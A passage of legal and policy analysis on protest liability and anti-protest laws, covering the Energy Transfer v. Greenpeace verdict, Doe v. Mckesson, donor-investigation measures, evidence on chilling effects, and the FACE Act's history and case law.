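Energy Transfer, the company that built the Dakota Access Pipeline, has since won far more from the advocacy group Greenpeace than any of these statutes would have imposed. It first sued in federal court in 2017 under a racketeering law. A judge dismissed that claim in February 2019, and a week later the company sued again in a North Dakota state court. The defendants were Greenpeace USA, the Netherlands-based Greenpeace International, and Greenpeace Fund, which raises money.

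The lawsuit combined two sets of claims. The company's lawyers called the first the "ground torts," according to *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2025). These covered trespass, damage to equipment and extra security costs. The second set concerned speech. The company alleged that Greenpeace had defamed it in nine statements, including one that the company had deliberately desecrated burial grounds. It also alleged that Greenpeace had interfered with its business by turning banks against it.

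The company argued that Greenpeace had taken over a small, disorganized local dispute. The company's lawyer, Trey Cox, said Greenpeace had paid professional protesters, run trainings, passed on intelligence about the route and sent lockboxes, which protesters use to attach themselves to equipment (Insurance Journal, 2025). The jury saw documents that supported some of this. In one email, quoted by Legal Newsline, Greenpeace USA's director, Annie Leonard, told a board member that the group had raised $78,000 for direct action, sent trainers, and "built and donated more than 30 lockboxes." In another, reported by The Washington Times (2025), Nick Tilsen of the Indigenous Peoples Power Project (IP3), a training group, wrote that IP3 could not have provided so much training without Greenpeace's money. Police arrested Tilsen about two weeks later for tying himself to construction equipment, and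 he later sued over South Dakota's law.

In its brief for a new trial, Greenpeace (2026) answered that only six of its employees went to a protest that drew about 100,000 people. IP3 ran the trainings, which taught nonviolence and discouraged property damage. Greenpeace also argued that any lockboxes it made were the type that joins two people together, not the type police found on machinery. It pointed out that the company's own witnesses, including an executive and the county sheriff, could not connect Greenpeace to the damage.

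On March 19, 2025, the nine jurors found all three organizations liable for a total of about $667 million. Newsday reported that Greenpeace USA's share was nearly $404 million and the others' were roughly $131 million each. Energy Transfer called the verdict a win for people who understand "the difference between the right to free speech and breaking the law."

That description doesn't fit Greenpeace International well. The jury cleared it of every property claim, according to Justice Tufte's opinion in a related appeal, *Energy Transfer, et al. v. Gion, et al* (2026). It owed its $131 million for defamation, interference with business, and conspiracy. Greenpeace says its role was to sign a letter to banks in November 2016, along with more than 500 other groups. The brief quotes the trial judge, James Gion, who wrote that the conspiracy verdict rested on signatures on that letter "and little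 more."

*Claiborne* gives a group little protection against a claim over its own false statements. The usual safeguard comes from defamation law, which requires a public figure to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. Greenpeace says the company did not meet that standard.

In its ground claims, the company had good evidence that Greenpeace supported civil disobedience. A lockbox is designed to make protesters hard to remove, and it is hard to believe that a group supplying thirty of them expected only lawful rallies. That could justify making Greenpeace pay for delays caused by people locked to machines, if the company traced those delays to Greenpeace's help, but not for burned equipment. Greenpeace argued that the jury had awarded all of the company's unbudgeted protest costs from July 2016 to May 2019, including costs from other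 states and from before Greenpeace's staff arrived. If that is right, the award looks much like the one the Supreme Court overturned in *Claiborne*.

Gion cut the award to $345,358,436 in October 2025. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Energy Transfer LP v. Greenpeace International*, he found no evidence that the developers owned an interest in the land on which they claimed trespass, or that anyone had disabled equipment for a significant time. He also removed duplicate defamation damages and reduced the conspiracy damages. *Judge orders Greenpeace to pay $345 million in pipeline lawsuit* (Dura, 2025) reports that he let most of the remaining claims stand because the jury could fairly have decided them as it did.

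Gion entered final judgment on February 27, 2026, with 11% annual interest from the date of the verdict, or about $38 million a year. Greenpeace asked for a new trial, saying that many residents of Morton County, where the jury sat, had bad memories of the protests and that someone had mailed residents material hostile to the protesters before the trial. Gion refused on November 2, 2026. KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026) reported that he reasoned that every juror had sworn to be impartial and that the appeal was the better place to argue over legal errors. Greenpeace said it would appeal to the North Dakota Supreme Court. Energy Transfer had earlier said it would appeal the reduction, so the amount could still rise or fall.

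Greenpeace calls the case a SLAPP, a strategic lawsuit against public participation, which a company files more to exhaust a critic than to win. That label is harder to apply after such a large award, which shows that the company could win. The process was still punishing for Greenpeace, which waited six years for a trial. Just after the trial began, the defendants warned that the bond needed to delay payment during an appeal "would effectively destroy" them. North Dakota has no law that lets a judge dismiss a SLAPP early, so Greenpeace International sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands. But in May 2026, the North Dakota Supreme Court ordered Gion to block the parts of that suit that attacked the basis of the North Dakota case.

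### Negligent protest

Energy Transfer accused Greenpeace of deliberate wrongdoing, but *Doe v. Mckesson* raises the possibility that a protest leader could be held liable for carelessness alone. In July 2016 DeRay Mckesson, a Black Lives Matter activist, helped lead a protest in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, after police killed Alton Sterling. Protesters blocked the highway outside police headquarters, and an unidentified person threw a hard object that badly injured an officer. The officer sued Mckesson, claiming that Mckesson should have foreseen violence when he led a crowd onto the highway. The officer did not claim that Mckesson threw the object or told anyone to throw it.

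The Fifth Circuit let this negligence claim go ahead in 2019. Judge Don Willett first joined that ruling, then changed his mind and dissented. The US Supreme Court sent the case back in 2020 so that the Louisiana Supreme Court could decide whether state law recognized such a duty. The Louisiana court found that it did, and in 2023 the Fifth Circuit allowed the claim again, by two votes to one. The majority held that *Claiborne* did not protect Mckesson from the consequences of his own unlawful conduct in organizing the blockade.

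A rule that an organizer pays only for violence he authorized, directed or ratified does little good if a plaintiff can recover for the same violence by calling it foreseeable. Most protests worth holding draw angry crowds, so an opponent can nearly always argue that somebody should have foreseen trouble. The officer's side of the case does have some appeal, since a concert promoter who carelessly overcrowds a hall has to pay the people who are hurt, and an injured officer may see no reason to treat a protest leader differently.

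The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in 2024. Justice Sotomayor wrote that the Court was expressing no view of the merits, and that the lower courts should now consider *Counterman*, which had since confirmed that incitement requires intent. The two sides kept litigating over the evidence. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning is binding on federal courts in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, all of which have critical infrastructure laws.

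### Following the money

Donors may also face federal investigation. National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), issued after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, directs the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate funders of organized political violence, along with the officers and employees of groups that support it. It also directs the Treasury to trace the money and the Internal Revenue Service to ensure that no tax-exempt organization finances such violence "directly or indirectly."

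Investigating the finances of people who commit political violence is ordinary police work, and a donor who knowingly pays for a firebomb is already committing a crime. The memorandum is too broad because it lists trespass, along with assault and rioting, among the politically motivated acts that should be domestic terrorism priorities. Agents could therefore treat a foundation that supports a group like Stop AI as a funder of terrorism because the group's members sat in a doorway. A memorandum cannot create a crime or override *Claiborne*, so the foundation would probably win in court. But it might still have to answer subpoenas or defend its tax exemption, and a group with two or three large donors could lose most of its budget if one of them stopped giving to avoid that trouble.

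A New Jersey bill, A 5555, would make it a felony, punishable by three to five years in prison, to knowingly provide money or other assets for the purpose of "facilitating" or "promoting" a riot or disorderly conduct. It was introduced on September 24, 2026, and is still pending. ICNL points out that a donor could be guilty without attending, and that New Jersey's definition of disorderly conduct includes "unreasonably loud and offensively coarse" language in public.

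The requirement of purpose would protect a donor who pays for a rally and merely suspects that some of the chants will be rude. But New Jersey already punishes people who purposely help someone else commit an offense, usually as severely as the offender, so the bill would mainly raise the penalty. Someone who bought a megaphone so that a protester could shout obscenities could face five years, while the protester would face at most 30 days in jail for disorderly conduct.

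A 5555 would also require groups to register with the state within 48 hours and disclose their main funders if they pay bail or legal costs for people arrested over a riot or disorderly conduct. A first failure to comply would be a misdemeanor, and a later one could bring 18 months in prison. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, partly because the state had demanded far more names than it used. New Jersey would have to show a closer connection than California did between the names and a crime it was trying to prevent.

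### One volunteer and a fence

Suppose a small AI-safety group trains forty volunteers for a lawful rally on the public road outside a data center. The trainers teach chants, first aid and how to respond to police orders, and they tell everyone to stay off the property. During the rally, one volunteer cuts the fence with bolt cutters and walks in. Repairs cost $3,000. The operator then spends $200,000 on extra guards.

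The volunteer has committed trespass and property damage, and in a state that lists data centers he may have committed a felony. The group should not be liable for either. It did not authorize, direct or ratify what he did, and he was not acting for it when he disobeyed its instructions. An Oklahoma-style fine would require proof that the group had agreed to the crime. *Mckesson* would not help the operator much, because the organizers did nothing unlawful themselves. A donor who paid for the training is even less connected to the crime. Small changes in the facts would change these conclusions.

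| What the group also did | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Its director messaged volunteers, "Bring bolt cutters, we're going in" | The group directed the act. It owes for the fence, and an Oklahoma-style law could fine it up to $1 million. |
| A trainer saw the bolt cutters and said nothing | Silence is not authorization, but it is the best evidence the operator could have for a negligence claim. |
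| It trained volunteers to block the gate | It planned an unlawful act and may owe for the delay. The fence is a separate act, though a court following *Mckesson* might call it foreseeable. |
| It posted a photo of the hole with the caption "We did this" | This could count as ratification. Praising the volunteer's courage is much safer, since approval of a crime is generally protected speech. |
| It paid for his lawyer | Helping him defend himself does not adopt his act. |
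| It published a false claim that the data center had poisoned a well | The group is responsible for its own statement, and could owe damages for defamation if it knew the claim was false or ignored signs that it was. |

Even on the original facts, the operator could sue for the whole $203,000 and allege that the training was a cover for sabotage. *Claiborne* would limit any recovery to losses that the unlawful act caused, which certainly include the cost of the fence and perhaps of some of the guards. But the group would have to hand over its emails and training slides and pay lawyers while a court worked that out. Most states have an anti-SLAPP law, which may let a judge dismiss such a suit early and order the operator to pay the group's legal fees. In North Dakota, which has no such law, the group might settle a case it would have won.

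## How far such laws deter lawful protest

The safety group in that example might also decide not to hold its rally. That would be a chilling effect if the rally would have been lawful, but if the group gave up a plan to block the gate, the law would have deterred a crime, as intended. Supporters say they want only to deter crime. The American Fuel and Petrochemical Manufacturers, a trade group for refiners, told Claims Journal (2019) that its lobbying was meant to protect people and property, "not chill First Amendment rights."

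A law that deters crime can easily be mistaken for one that deters lawful protest. Ashley Nicole McCray gave up civil disobedience in Oklahoma partly because of the state's law, but civil disobedience is a crime. Her decision would be evidence of a chilling effect on lawful protest only if she had also stopped marching or speaking.

### What organizers report

The most direct evidence that these laws have a chilling effect on lawful protest is testimony. Elly Page, a lawyer at ICNL, which campaigns against the laws, told a House subcommittee in September 2022 that people who wanted to protest lawfully but feared the penalties had "stayed home instead of speaking out" (Page (2022), in *Protecting Americans' Right to Peaceful Assembly*). She did not say how many people had stayed home or in which states.

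*Arresting Dissent* (2020), a study of 116 bills from 2015 to 2019 by the free-speech group PEN America, also drew on interviews. Interviews can explain how fear changes a person's plans, but they are a poor way to measure how common that fear is, because people with a story to tell are easier to find than people who never heard of the law.

Fear can also weaken a group without making anyone quit. In *On the Virtues of Information Security in the UK Climate Movement* (2025), British climate activists described a conflict between welcoming new members and protecting existing ones. A group worried about informers may vet newcomers and so recruit fewer people.

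People also act on what they have heard about a law, which may be harsher than the law itself. Page told the subcommittee that if a church group organized a protest in Oklahoma and one person trespassed, the group could face a conspiracy charge and a $1 million fine. If courts require proof that the group agreed to the trespass, an innocent church has little to fear, but a pastor who has heard only the warning might still cancel the protest. Both the statute's loose wording and the warning would be partly to blame.

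In *Petro-Security State Power and the Imaginaries of Extremism*, Jalbert, Wasserman and colleagues (2023) compared how 51 critical infrastructure trespass bills define crimes and present activists, their tactics and the organizations that help them as threats. They concluded that such bills erode the public's right to question pipelines. That conclusion rests on the wording of the bills, which cannot show whether anyone stopped protesting. They also found that bills were more likely in states with heavy investment in pipelines, disputes over particular pipelines, and conservative control, so any attempt to measure the laws' effects would need to account for these factors.

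### Counting protests

No published study appears to have tested whether the pipeline laws reduced lawful protest. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, predicted that their broad wording and steep penalties would discourage future activists. ACLED compared states in 2021 and found that most of those considering strict anti-protest laws had seen little violent or destructive protest. That finding helps assess whether the states needed new laws, but it doesn't show what effect the laws had once passed.

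The Crowd Counting Consortium, a project of Harvard and the University of Connecticut, has collected press reports of American protests since the Women's March of January 2017, and these could be used to study whether the laws deter protest. But comparing states with and without the laws would mislead, because legislators tended to introduce the bills where people were already fighting over pipelines. States with the laws could have more protest than other states even if the laws deterred a great deal of it. Comparing protest in a state before and after its law passed could also mislead, because protest can decline for other reasons. Protest against the Bayou Bridge Pipeline, for example, would have faded after the company finished it in 2019 even without the law.

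A better study would compare how the number of lawful pipeline rallies changed after 2018 in states that passed the laws and in states where governors vetoed similar bills, such as Minnesota and Wyoming. Suppose rallies fell from 40 a year to 20 where the bills became law, and from 40 to 30 where governors vetoed them. The laws would then account for roughly 10 of the 20 rallies lost each year, provided that the two groups would otherwise have seen the same decline. Researchers could test that assumption by checking whether protests on unrelated subjects changed similarly in both groups. They would also have to allow for which pipelines were under construction, and leave out blockades, since the laws are meant to prevent them.

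Even this study would have gaps. The Consortium's data begin only four months before Oklahoma's governor signed the first of the new laws. Press reports miss small vigils, and a rally of 50 people counts as one event even if another 50 stayed home. States don't routinely publish how often police use the laws, and ICNL has asked Congress to require annual figures. Data center laws could be easier to study than pipeline laws, because disputes are under way in nearly every state and researchers can start counting protests before legislators pass the bills.

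### Wikipedia after the Snowden leaks

Researchers have measured chilling effects more carefully for government surveillance than for protest laws. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden about the National Security Agency's internet monitoring. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) examined whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might make them look suspicious.

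He chose 48 English-language articles that matched terms on a Department of Homeland Security watch list for terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack." He tracked their monthly traffic from January 2012 to August 2014. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so deterred crime would be an unlikely explanation for a fall in traffic.

Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the leaks to 2.25 million after them, a drop of about 19%. Because views might already have been declining, Penney also fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the leaks. This method, an interrupted time series, showed an immediate drop of more than 30%. The article on Hamas had distorted the figures, because its readership soared during the Gaza wars of November 2012 and July 2014. Without it, the drop was just under 25%. Views had been growing by about 41,000 a month before the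 leaks, and they shrank by about 26,000 a month afterward.

Only part of this fall was due to fear, because traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% at the same time. That leaves about ten percentage points to attribute to the leaks, which is still twice the 5% fall that two other researchers, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, had found in Google searches for sensitive terms.

Penney's comparison with less sensitive articles gives a smaller figure, about seven percentage points. Views of the 30 terrorism articles that raised the most privacy concerns fell by 26%, while views of articles about domestic security agencies fell by about 19% after he removed two outliers. The second drop was not statistically significant. The reversed trend in views of the terrorism articles is better evidence of deterrence, because the security articles showed no such change.

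The study's implications for protest are uncertain. A curious reader loses almost nothing by skipping an article, while someone who expects a data center next door has a strong reason to turn up, so protesters may be harder to deter. But reading at home is private and carries very little risk, and if some people gave up even that, others might well avoid a rally where police are taking photographs. The study is most relevant to police monitoring, such as the Philadelphia bulletin that listed complaints about utility bills as warning signs, and less relevant to longer criminal sentences.

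### What a lawful protester stands to lose

A rough calculation shows how a law against trespass can affect someone who never plans to trespass. Suppose two people oppose a pipeline. One climbs the fence and sits on an excavator. The other, a nurse, stands on the public road with a sign. For each of them:

Expected cost = chance of arrest × (cost of arrest + chance of conviction after arrest × cost of conviction)

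The figures here are invented. A misdemeanor arrest costs $2,000 in bail, legal fees and missed work, and a conviction adds $3,000. A felony arrest costs $15,000, because the lawyer charges more and the case may last for years. A felony conviction adds $150,000, which includes a $10,000 fine (the maximum in North Dakota), $20,000 in wages lost during six months in jail, and $6,000 a year in lost earnings for 20 years because employers are wary of a felony record.

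| Protester | Chance of arrest | Chance of conviction after arrest | Expected cost, misdemeanor | Expected cost, felony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence climber | 50% | 50% | $1,750 | $45,000 |
| Nurse on the road, clear wording | 1% | 5% | $22 | $225 |
| Nurse on the road, vague wording | 5% | 20% | $130 | $2,250 |

The felony law raises the fence climber's expected cost of protesting about 26-fold, as its sponsors intended. But a vague felony law also raises the nurse's expected cost of standing on a public road about a hundredfold, from $22 to $2,250, which is more than the fence climber faces under an ordinary trespass law. The heavier penalties and the vague wording each account for a factor of ten.

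The size of the effect depends on the numbers assumed. The nurse's risk might be lower in Louisiana, where a federal appeals court has read the law to exclude public sidewalks, but only if she and the local deputies know about the ruling. Penalties also vary. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, notes that Indiana's law allows up to 30 months in prison for trespass, while Montana's allows six months or a $1,500 fine. Under Montana's penalties, the nurse's result would be close to the one in the misdemeanor column.

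The nurse has reason to fear arrest even if she is certain no jury would convict her. None of the 48 people accused under the Louisiana and Texas laws has a felony conviction from those protests. If the chance of conviction is zero and the vague wording is unchanged, her expected cost is still $750, all from the arrest. The dollar figures also leave out some consequences of a felony conviction. Federal law generally bars people with felony convictions from owning guns, some states bar them from voting for years, and noncitizens may face deportation. A licensing board might end the nurse's career, and many people would skip an afternoon's protest to avoid even a tiny chance of that.

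Vague wording also affects people who help protesters. Sierra Club's *States Are Criminalizing Environmental Protest* raises the question of whether someone who gives a trespasser water would be liable. Most lawyers would probably say no, but a volunteer may not have a lawyer to consult.

### When repression draws people in

Punishment can also make people more determined. *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions* (Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues, 2026) surveyed subscribers to the mailing list of Extinction Rebellion UK, a climate group known for blocking roads. Of the 1,375 people in the final sample, 34% reported surveillance, 13% had been arrested, and 1% had been jailed. Those with more experience of repression were more willing to join roadblocks and occupations. This experience predicted their willingness more strongly than any other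 factor in the study, including how often they had taken part before.

People who expected repression tended to feel more fear, anger and contempt. Frightened people were less willing to break rules, while anger and contempt made people more willing. Fear made no measurable difference to people's intention to take part in lawful action such as marches and petitions, but anger was associated with a stronger intention. This is some evidence against a large chilling effect among committed activists.

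However, the survey was unlikely to reach people whom the law had frightened away. The researchers invited about 160,000 subscribers, and fewer than 1% ended up in the sample. Anyone who had left the mailing list out of fear received no invitation. The median age was 63, and many respondents were retired, so they had no employer to worry about. Among younger activists, those who had experienced more repression were less inclined to take part in lawful protest. The survey also asked about intentions, and only once, so it may be that people who are willing to block roads get arrested more often.

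A statute may provoke less backlash than police action does. Suh and Tarrow argue in *Suppression by Stealth* that legislatures can suppress protest with less risk of public opposition because most people don't notice what they do. A statute may also provoke less backlash than the actions of a company's guards. The clashes at Standing Rock, where the pipeline owner's private security firm used attack dogs on protesters, made national news, but probably few people outside Oklahoma could have named the bill that followed there.

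Individual stories of defiance need the same care. The Sierra Club article describes Gina Cunningham, a Miami artist who drove to Standing Rock with cash for bail and fines, and presents her as someone the new laws had not deterred. But she had been prepared for arrest from the start, and the next protest she planned to join was in Canada, where American laws don't apply. The Bayou Bridge protests continued after Louisiana's amendment took effect, and Greenpeace activists hung from a Houston bridge eleven days after the Texas law took effect. These cases show that the laws failed to stop some people who were willing to risk arrest, but not whether the laws deterred people who wanted to protest lawfully.

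Repression may also change what activists do. Berglund (2025), who led a University of Bristol project on the subject, writes that climate activists are adapting their tactics to reach a wider audience. Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues note that Extinction Rebellion UK paused its disruption of the public in 2022 and that Just Stop Oil, a more confrontational group, has disbanded. Some activists have turned to secret sabotage. That should worry anyone who wants to protect data centers, since saboteurs are harder for the police to identify than people who sit down at a gate. The evidence for a shift to sabotage is anecdotal, though, and any large movement could produce a few saboteurs even without repression.

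### Who can sue over a chilling effect

People whom a law deters from protesting have trouble challenging it in court. A federal plaintiff needs standing, which requires an injury that has happened or is imminent. The activists who objected to Army surveillance in *Laird v. Tatum* lost because they had shown only a "subjective 'chill.'" The Supreme Court ruled similarly in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) against lawyers and journalists who had been flying abroad to meet contacts because they feared that the government was listening to their calls. The Court called the fear too speculative and held that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that might never come.

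A credible threat of prosecution can allow someone to challenge a law before being arrested. In *Steffel v. Thompson* (1974), police had told a man handing out leaflets against the Vietnam War at a Georgia shopping center that they would arrest him if he didn't stop. He left, and they arrested a companion who stayed. The Supreme Court let the man who left challenge the trespass law. Under later cases, a plaintiff must show that she intends to do something the Constitution arguably protects, that the statute arguably forbids it, and that there is a credible threat of prosecution.

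The nurse could meet this test if she planned a vigil on a particular road, the statute punished "impeding" construction, and the sheriff had arrested people for similar vigils or refused to rule out doing so. She could stay home in the meantime, as long as she could show that she would be protesting if not for the law. Vague wording would help her, since it would make it easier to argue that the statute covers a vigil.

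The groups that challenged South Dakota's riot boosting law won a court order against it before the state had used it on anyone. Plaintiffs elsewhere have found it harder to challenge such laws before they are enforced. McCray and her allies in Oklahoma never got the arrests they wanted for a test case. By the time a court decided the Louisiana lawsuit, the only plaintiffs left were three people whom deputies had arrested.

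In 2026 the Supreme Court made it easier for groups to sue when an official demands their donors' names. The case involved First Choice Women's Resource Centers, which runs anti-abortion pregnancy centers in New Jersey. Matthew Platkin, then the state's attorney general, sent it a subpoena for information about its donors. The subpoena carried no penalty until a court enforced it, and the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that First Choice had sued too early.

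On April 29, 2026, the justices unanimously reversed that ruling, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026). They held that the demand itself had injured the group. Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026) quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch as writing that such demands "chill" the right of association even if only government officials will see the names. He compared the demand to Alabama's attempt in the 1950s to obtain the NAACP's membership lists.

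The decision did not settle whether the subpoena was lawful. *First Choice Decision Analysis* (2026), from Americans United for Life, an anti-abortion group that supports the ruling, quotes Gorsuch as writing that the Court was "not asked to decide the merits." The case went back to the Third Circuit.

The ruling protects groups regardless of their cause. If a state attorney general investigating a blockade demanded the donor list of a group like Stop AI, the group could now ask a federal court to intervene before it handed over any names. The ruling would help much less if the group knew only that police were reading its posts. It would still have to show a specific injury under *Laird*, and a study like Penney's, which shows that surveillance frightens people in general, would not prove that surveillance had injured this group.

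## The clinic-access law and where it puts the line between protest and threat

The pipeline laws are recent, and prosecutors have seldom used them. The Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act of 1994, or FACE Act, is older, and courts have been interpreting it for three decades. The act makes it a federal offense to use force, threats of force or physical obstruction against people at reproductive health clinics or places of worship.

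### Why Congress acted

In the late 1980s the anti-abortion group Operation Rescue began organizing mass blockades, in which people sat in front of clinic doors. In 1991 it drew thousands of protesters to Wichita, Kansas. The next spring it tried to repeat the event in Buffalo, New York, where the authorities arrested more than 600 people, according to the encyclopedia article *Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act (1994)*. Other opponents of abortion set fire to clinics or vandalized them.

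Two events in early 1993 strengthened the case for a federal law. In January the Supreme Court held, in *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic*, that clinics could not use a civil rights law from the 1870s to stop blockades. On March 10 Michael Griffin shot and killed Dr. David Gunn as he entered a clinic in Pensacola, Florida. Members of Congress introduced the FACE Act 13 days later, according to the law review comment *In Your F.A.C.E*. It passed with support from both parties, and President Clinton signed it in May 1994 (Lucas 2025, *Trump DOJ's limits on FACE Act enforcement fuel concern from abortion providers*).

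Murder, arson and trespass were already crimes, but supporters of a federal law argued that local authorities were not enforcing the existing laws. The First Amendment Encyclopedia cites the "inability or unwillingness" of local officials to protect clinics. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, later collected examples in *Abortion Clinics* (1998). One police official said that his department had needed federal prosecutions because the local district attorney would not charge anti-abortion activists. A clinic representative described protesters who blockaded, spent a few days in jail and then blockaded again.

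That argument is hard to apply to data centers, because local officials in Claremore and San Francisco were willing to act. Claremore had a farmer taken to jail after he spoke for a few seconds too long, and San Francisco jailed a retired teacher for blocking a door.

### Violence before and after

GAO interviewed representatives of 42 clinics and asked which kinds of incidents the clinics had experienced in the two years before the Act and in the two years ending in March 1998.

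| Incident | Clinics reporting it, June 1992 to May 1994 | Clinics reporting it, April 1996 to March 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Blockades | 27 | 6 |
| Invasions | 25 | 10 |
| Assaults | 23 | 10 |
| Death threats | 31 | 16 |
| Vandalism | 36 | 19 |
| Arson | 5 | 1 |
| Picketing | 41 | 42 |

The sample probably exaggerates the improvement. Abortion rights groups chose these clinics because they had been targeted unusually often before the Act, and places picked at their worst tend to improve even without a new law. But the method could also hide some improvement. Interviewers asked only whether each kind of incident had happened, so a clinic that went from twenty blockades to one would show no change.

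In a broader survey by the Feminist Majority Foundation, an abortion rights group, the share of clinics reporting severe violence, which included blockades and death threats as well as bombings, fell from 51.9% in 1994 to 38.6% in 1995 and 22.2% in 1998. This comparison also starts from the worst year on record. The decline was uneven. The foundation's *1996 Clinic Violence Survey Report* found that the share of clinics reporting blockades had leveled off at 6.4%, while bombings and chemical attacks had become slightly more common.

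Thirty-five of the 42 clinics credited the Act with reducing or deterring incidents. But 31 clinics said other things had also helped, including local court orders, better policing and public disgust at the killings. Some police officials told GAO that serious trouble had ended in their cities before 1994, and the head of one abortion rights group said blockades had already been declining.

Blockades fell by 78% in the GAO sample, while vandalism and death threats fell by about half, which helps to separate these causes. The Act changed the risks most for blockaders, who had faced a few days in a local jail and now faced federal prosecution. It changed little for arsonists, who already risked much longer sentences under the federal explosives law. The Act therefore probably explains much of the fall in blockades but less of the fall in arson, which involved only a handful of clinics. The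 Act did not end the killings. Paul Hill murdered Dr. John Britton two months after it took effect, and a gunman killed Dr. Barnett Slepian in October 1998.

The Act may also have deterred lawful protest. Pickets still appeared at all 42 clinics, but 17 clinics said they came less often, and 26 said they had become less severe. One respondent described the new protests as "prayer vigils." A representative of a national anti-abortion group told GAO that the Act had a "chilling effect" because many members would not risk federal charges. He did not say whether those members had given up only blockades or had stopped picketing too. Three clinics and one anti-abortion group thought that the Act had driven away peaceful protesters or left behind a more violent fringe.

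### What the statute forbids

The U.S. Code's *Freedom of access to clinic entrances* covers interfering with people by force, threat of force, or physical obstruction. A separate clause covers intentional damage to a clinic or place of worship. Someone who shouts at patients from the sidewalk or calls a doctor a murderer has done none of these things.

The offender must intentionally injure, intimidate or interfere with someone, or try to, by force, threat of force or physical obstruction. At a clinic, the offender must also act because the person is obtaining or providing reproductive health services, or in order to intimidate people out of doing so. A landlord who locks a clinic's doors over unpaid rent obstructs patients, but not for either of those reasons.

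The definitions narrow the offense further:

- To "intimidate" is to put a person in "reasonable apprehension of bodily harm" to themselves or someone else. Shame and distress don't count.
- To "interfere with" is to restrict a person's freedom of movement.
- "Physical obstruction" means making the way in or out impassable, or making passage "unreasonably difficult or hazardous."

The last definition is partly vague. Ten people lying across a doorway make it impassable, but whether ten people walking in a slow circle in front of it make entry unreasonably difficult depends on the gaps between them and how long patients have to wait.

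Penalties rise with the harm, and peaceful obstruction has its own lower scale.

| Offense | First conviction | Later conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent physical obstruction only | Up to 6 months and $10,000 | Up to 18 months and $25,000 |
| Force, threats or property damage | Up to 1 year | Up to 3 years |
| Any offense that causes bodily injury | Up to 10 years | Up to 10 years |
| Any offense that causes death | Up to life | Up to life |

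If a similar law had covered AI companies when Wynd Kaufmyn blockaded OpenAI, the chain on the door would have counted as a physical obstruction, and as a first offender she would have faced at most six months in prison. Prosecutors would also have had to prove that she meant to restrict someone's movement, which would have been difficult because the offices were closed. Louisiana's pipeline law, by contrast, allows up to five years even if nobody is trying to get past.

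Patients and clinic workers can also sue for damages, including punitive damages, and for a court order telling a protester to stay away. They can choose a fixed $5,000 for each violation instead of proving a financial loss. The US attorney general and state attorneys general can sue too, and courts can impose civil penalties of up to $25,000.

The Act also bars courts from reading it to prohibit peaceful picketing or any other expressive conduct that the First Amendment protects. It leaves state trespass laws in force.

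Senator Orrin Hatch proposed adding protection for places of worship in an attempt to defeat the bill, according to a former Judiciary Committee staffer cited in *Minnesota FACE Off* (Bower, Columbus and Edwards, 2026). Senator Ted Kennedy surprised Hatch's side by accepting the amendment, pointing to attacks on Black churches.

### Why courts upheld it

By September 1998, GAO had found 46 cases under the Act, and every constitutional challenge had ultimately failed. *Abortion Protesting* (Patel, Dozier and colleagues, 2022) divides the challenges into First Amendment claims and claims that Congress had exceeded its power over interstate commerce.

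The First Amendment claims failed mainly because the Act punishes conduct. The Constitution does not protect assaulting a nurse, and *Cox v. Louisiana* had already established that demonstrators may not cordon off an entrance. Challengers argued that the Act's motive requirement singled out people who oppose abortion. In *United States v. Dinwiddie* (1996), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, responded that strikers who blocked a clinic to stop women from getting abortions would break the law even if their signs complained only about pay. It added that a law does not discriminate by viewpoint merely because people with one viewpoint break it more often. The Seventh Circuit stressed in 1998 that the Act also covers centers that counsel women against abortion, so a supporter of abortion rights who firebombs one violates it.

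Opponents were not persuaded. Monica Miller, an anti-abortion activist whom the government sued under the Act, told Lucas that it "went after a particular social justice group for higher penalties." Critics of pipeline laws make a similar complaint. Someone who chains the door of a fur shop commits a local misdemeanor, while someone who does the same at a clinic commits a federal crime, and legislators knew that the anti-abortion movement was blocking clinics.

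Congress can reasonably respond to violence where it is happening, and the Act's wording protects both sides of the abortion debate, so the claim that the text discriminates fails. The separate claim that prosecutors have enforced the Act against only one side requires evidence about whom they charged.

The argument that Congress lacked the power to pass the clinic-access law has become somewhat stronger since *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). Congress relied on its powers to regulate interstate commerce and to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs*, it removed most of the support for using the Fourteenth Amendment, so the clinic provisions now depend largely on the commerce power.

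### The Nuremberg Files

The hardest question under the Act is what counts as a "threat of force" when nobody makes an explicit threat. The leading case is *Planned Parenthood of the Columbia/Willamette, Inc. v. American Coalition of Life Activists*, which the Ninth Circuit decided six to five in 2002.

Before three doctors, including Gunn and Britton, were killed, activists had circulated police-style "wanted" posters naming each of them. Many in Operation Rescue condemned the violence. Activists who refused formed the American Coalition of Life Activists (ACLA) in 1994.

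In January 1995 ACLA unveiled a poster headed "GUILTY" that named thirteen doctors as "The Deadly Dozen" and printed several home addresses. It offered $5,000 for information leading to their arrest, conviction and loss of license. The next day the FBI offered the doctors protection and advised them to wear bulletproof vests. An allied magazine that knew of the FBI's warning then reprinted the poster in an issue with the grim reaper on the cover. That August ACLA released a similar poster about Dr. Robert Crist, which urged people to write to him, hand out leaflets and picket his neighborhood.

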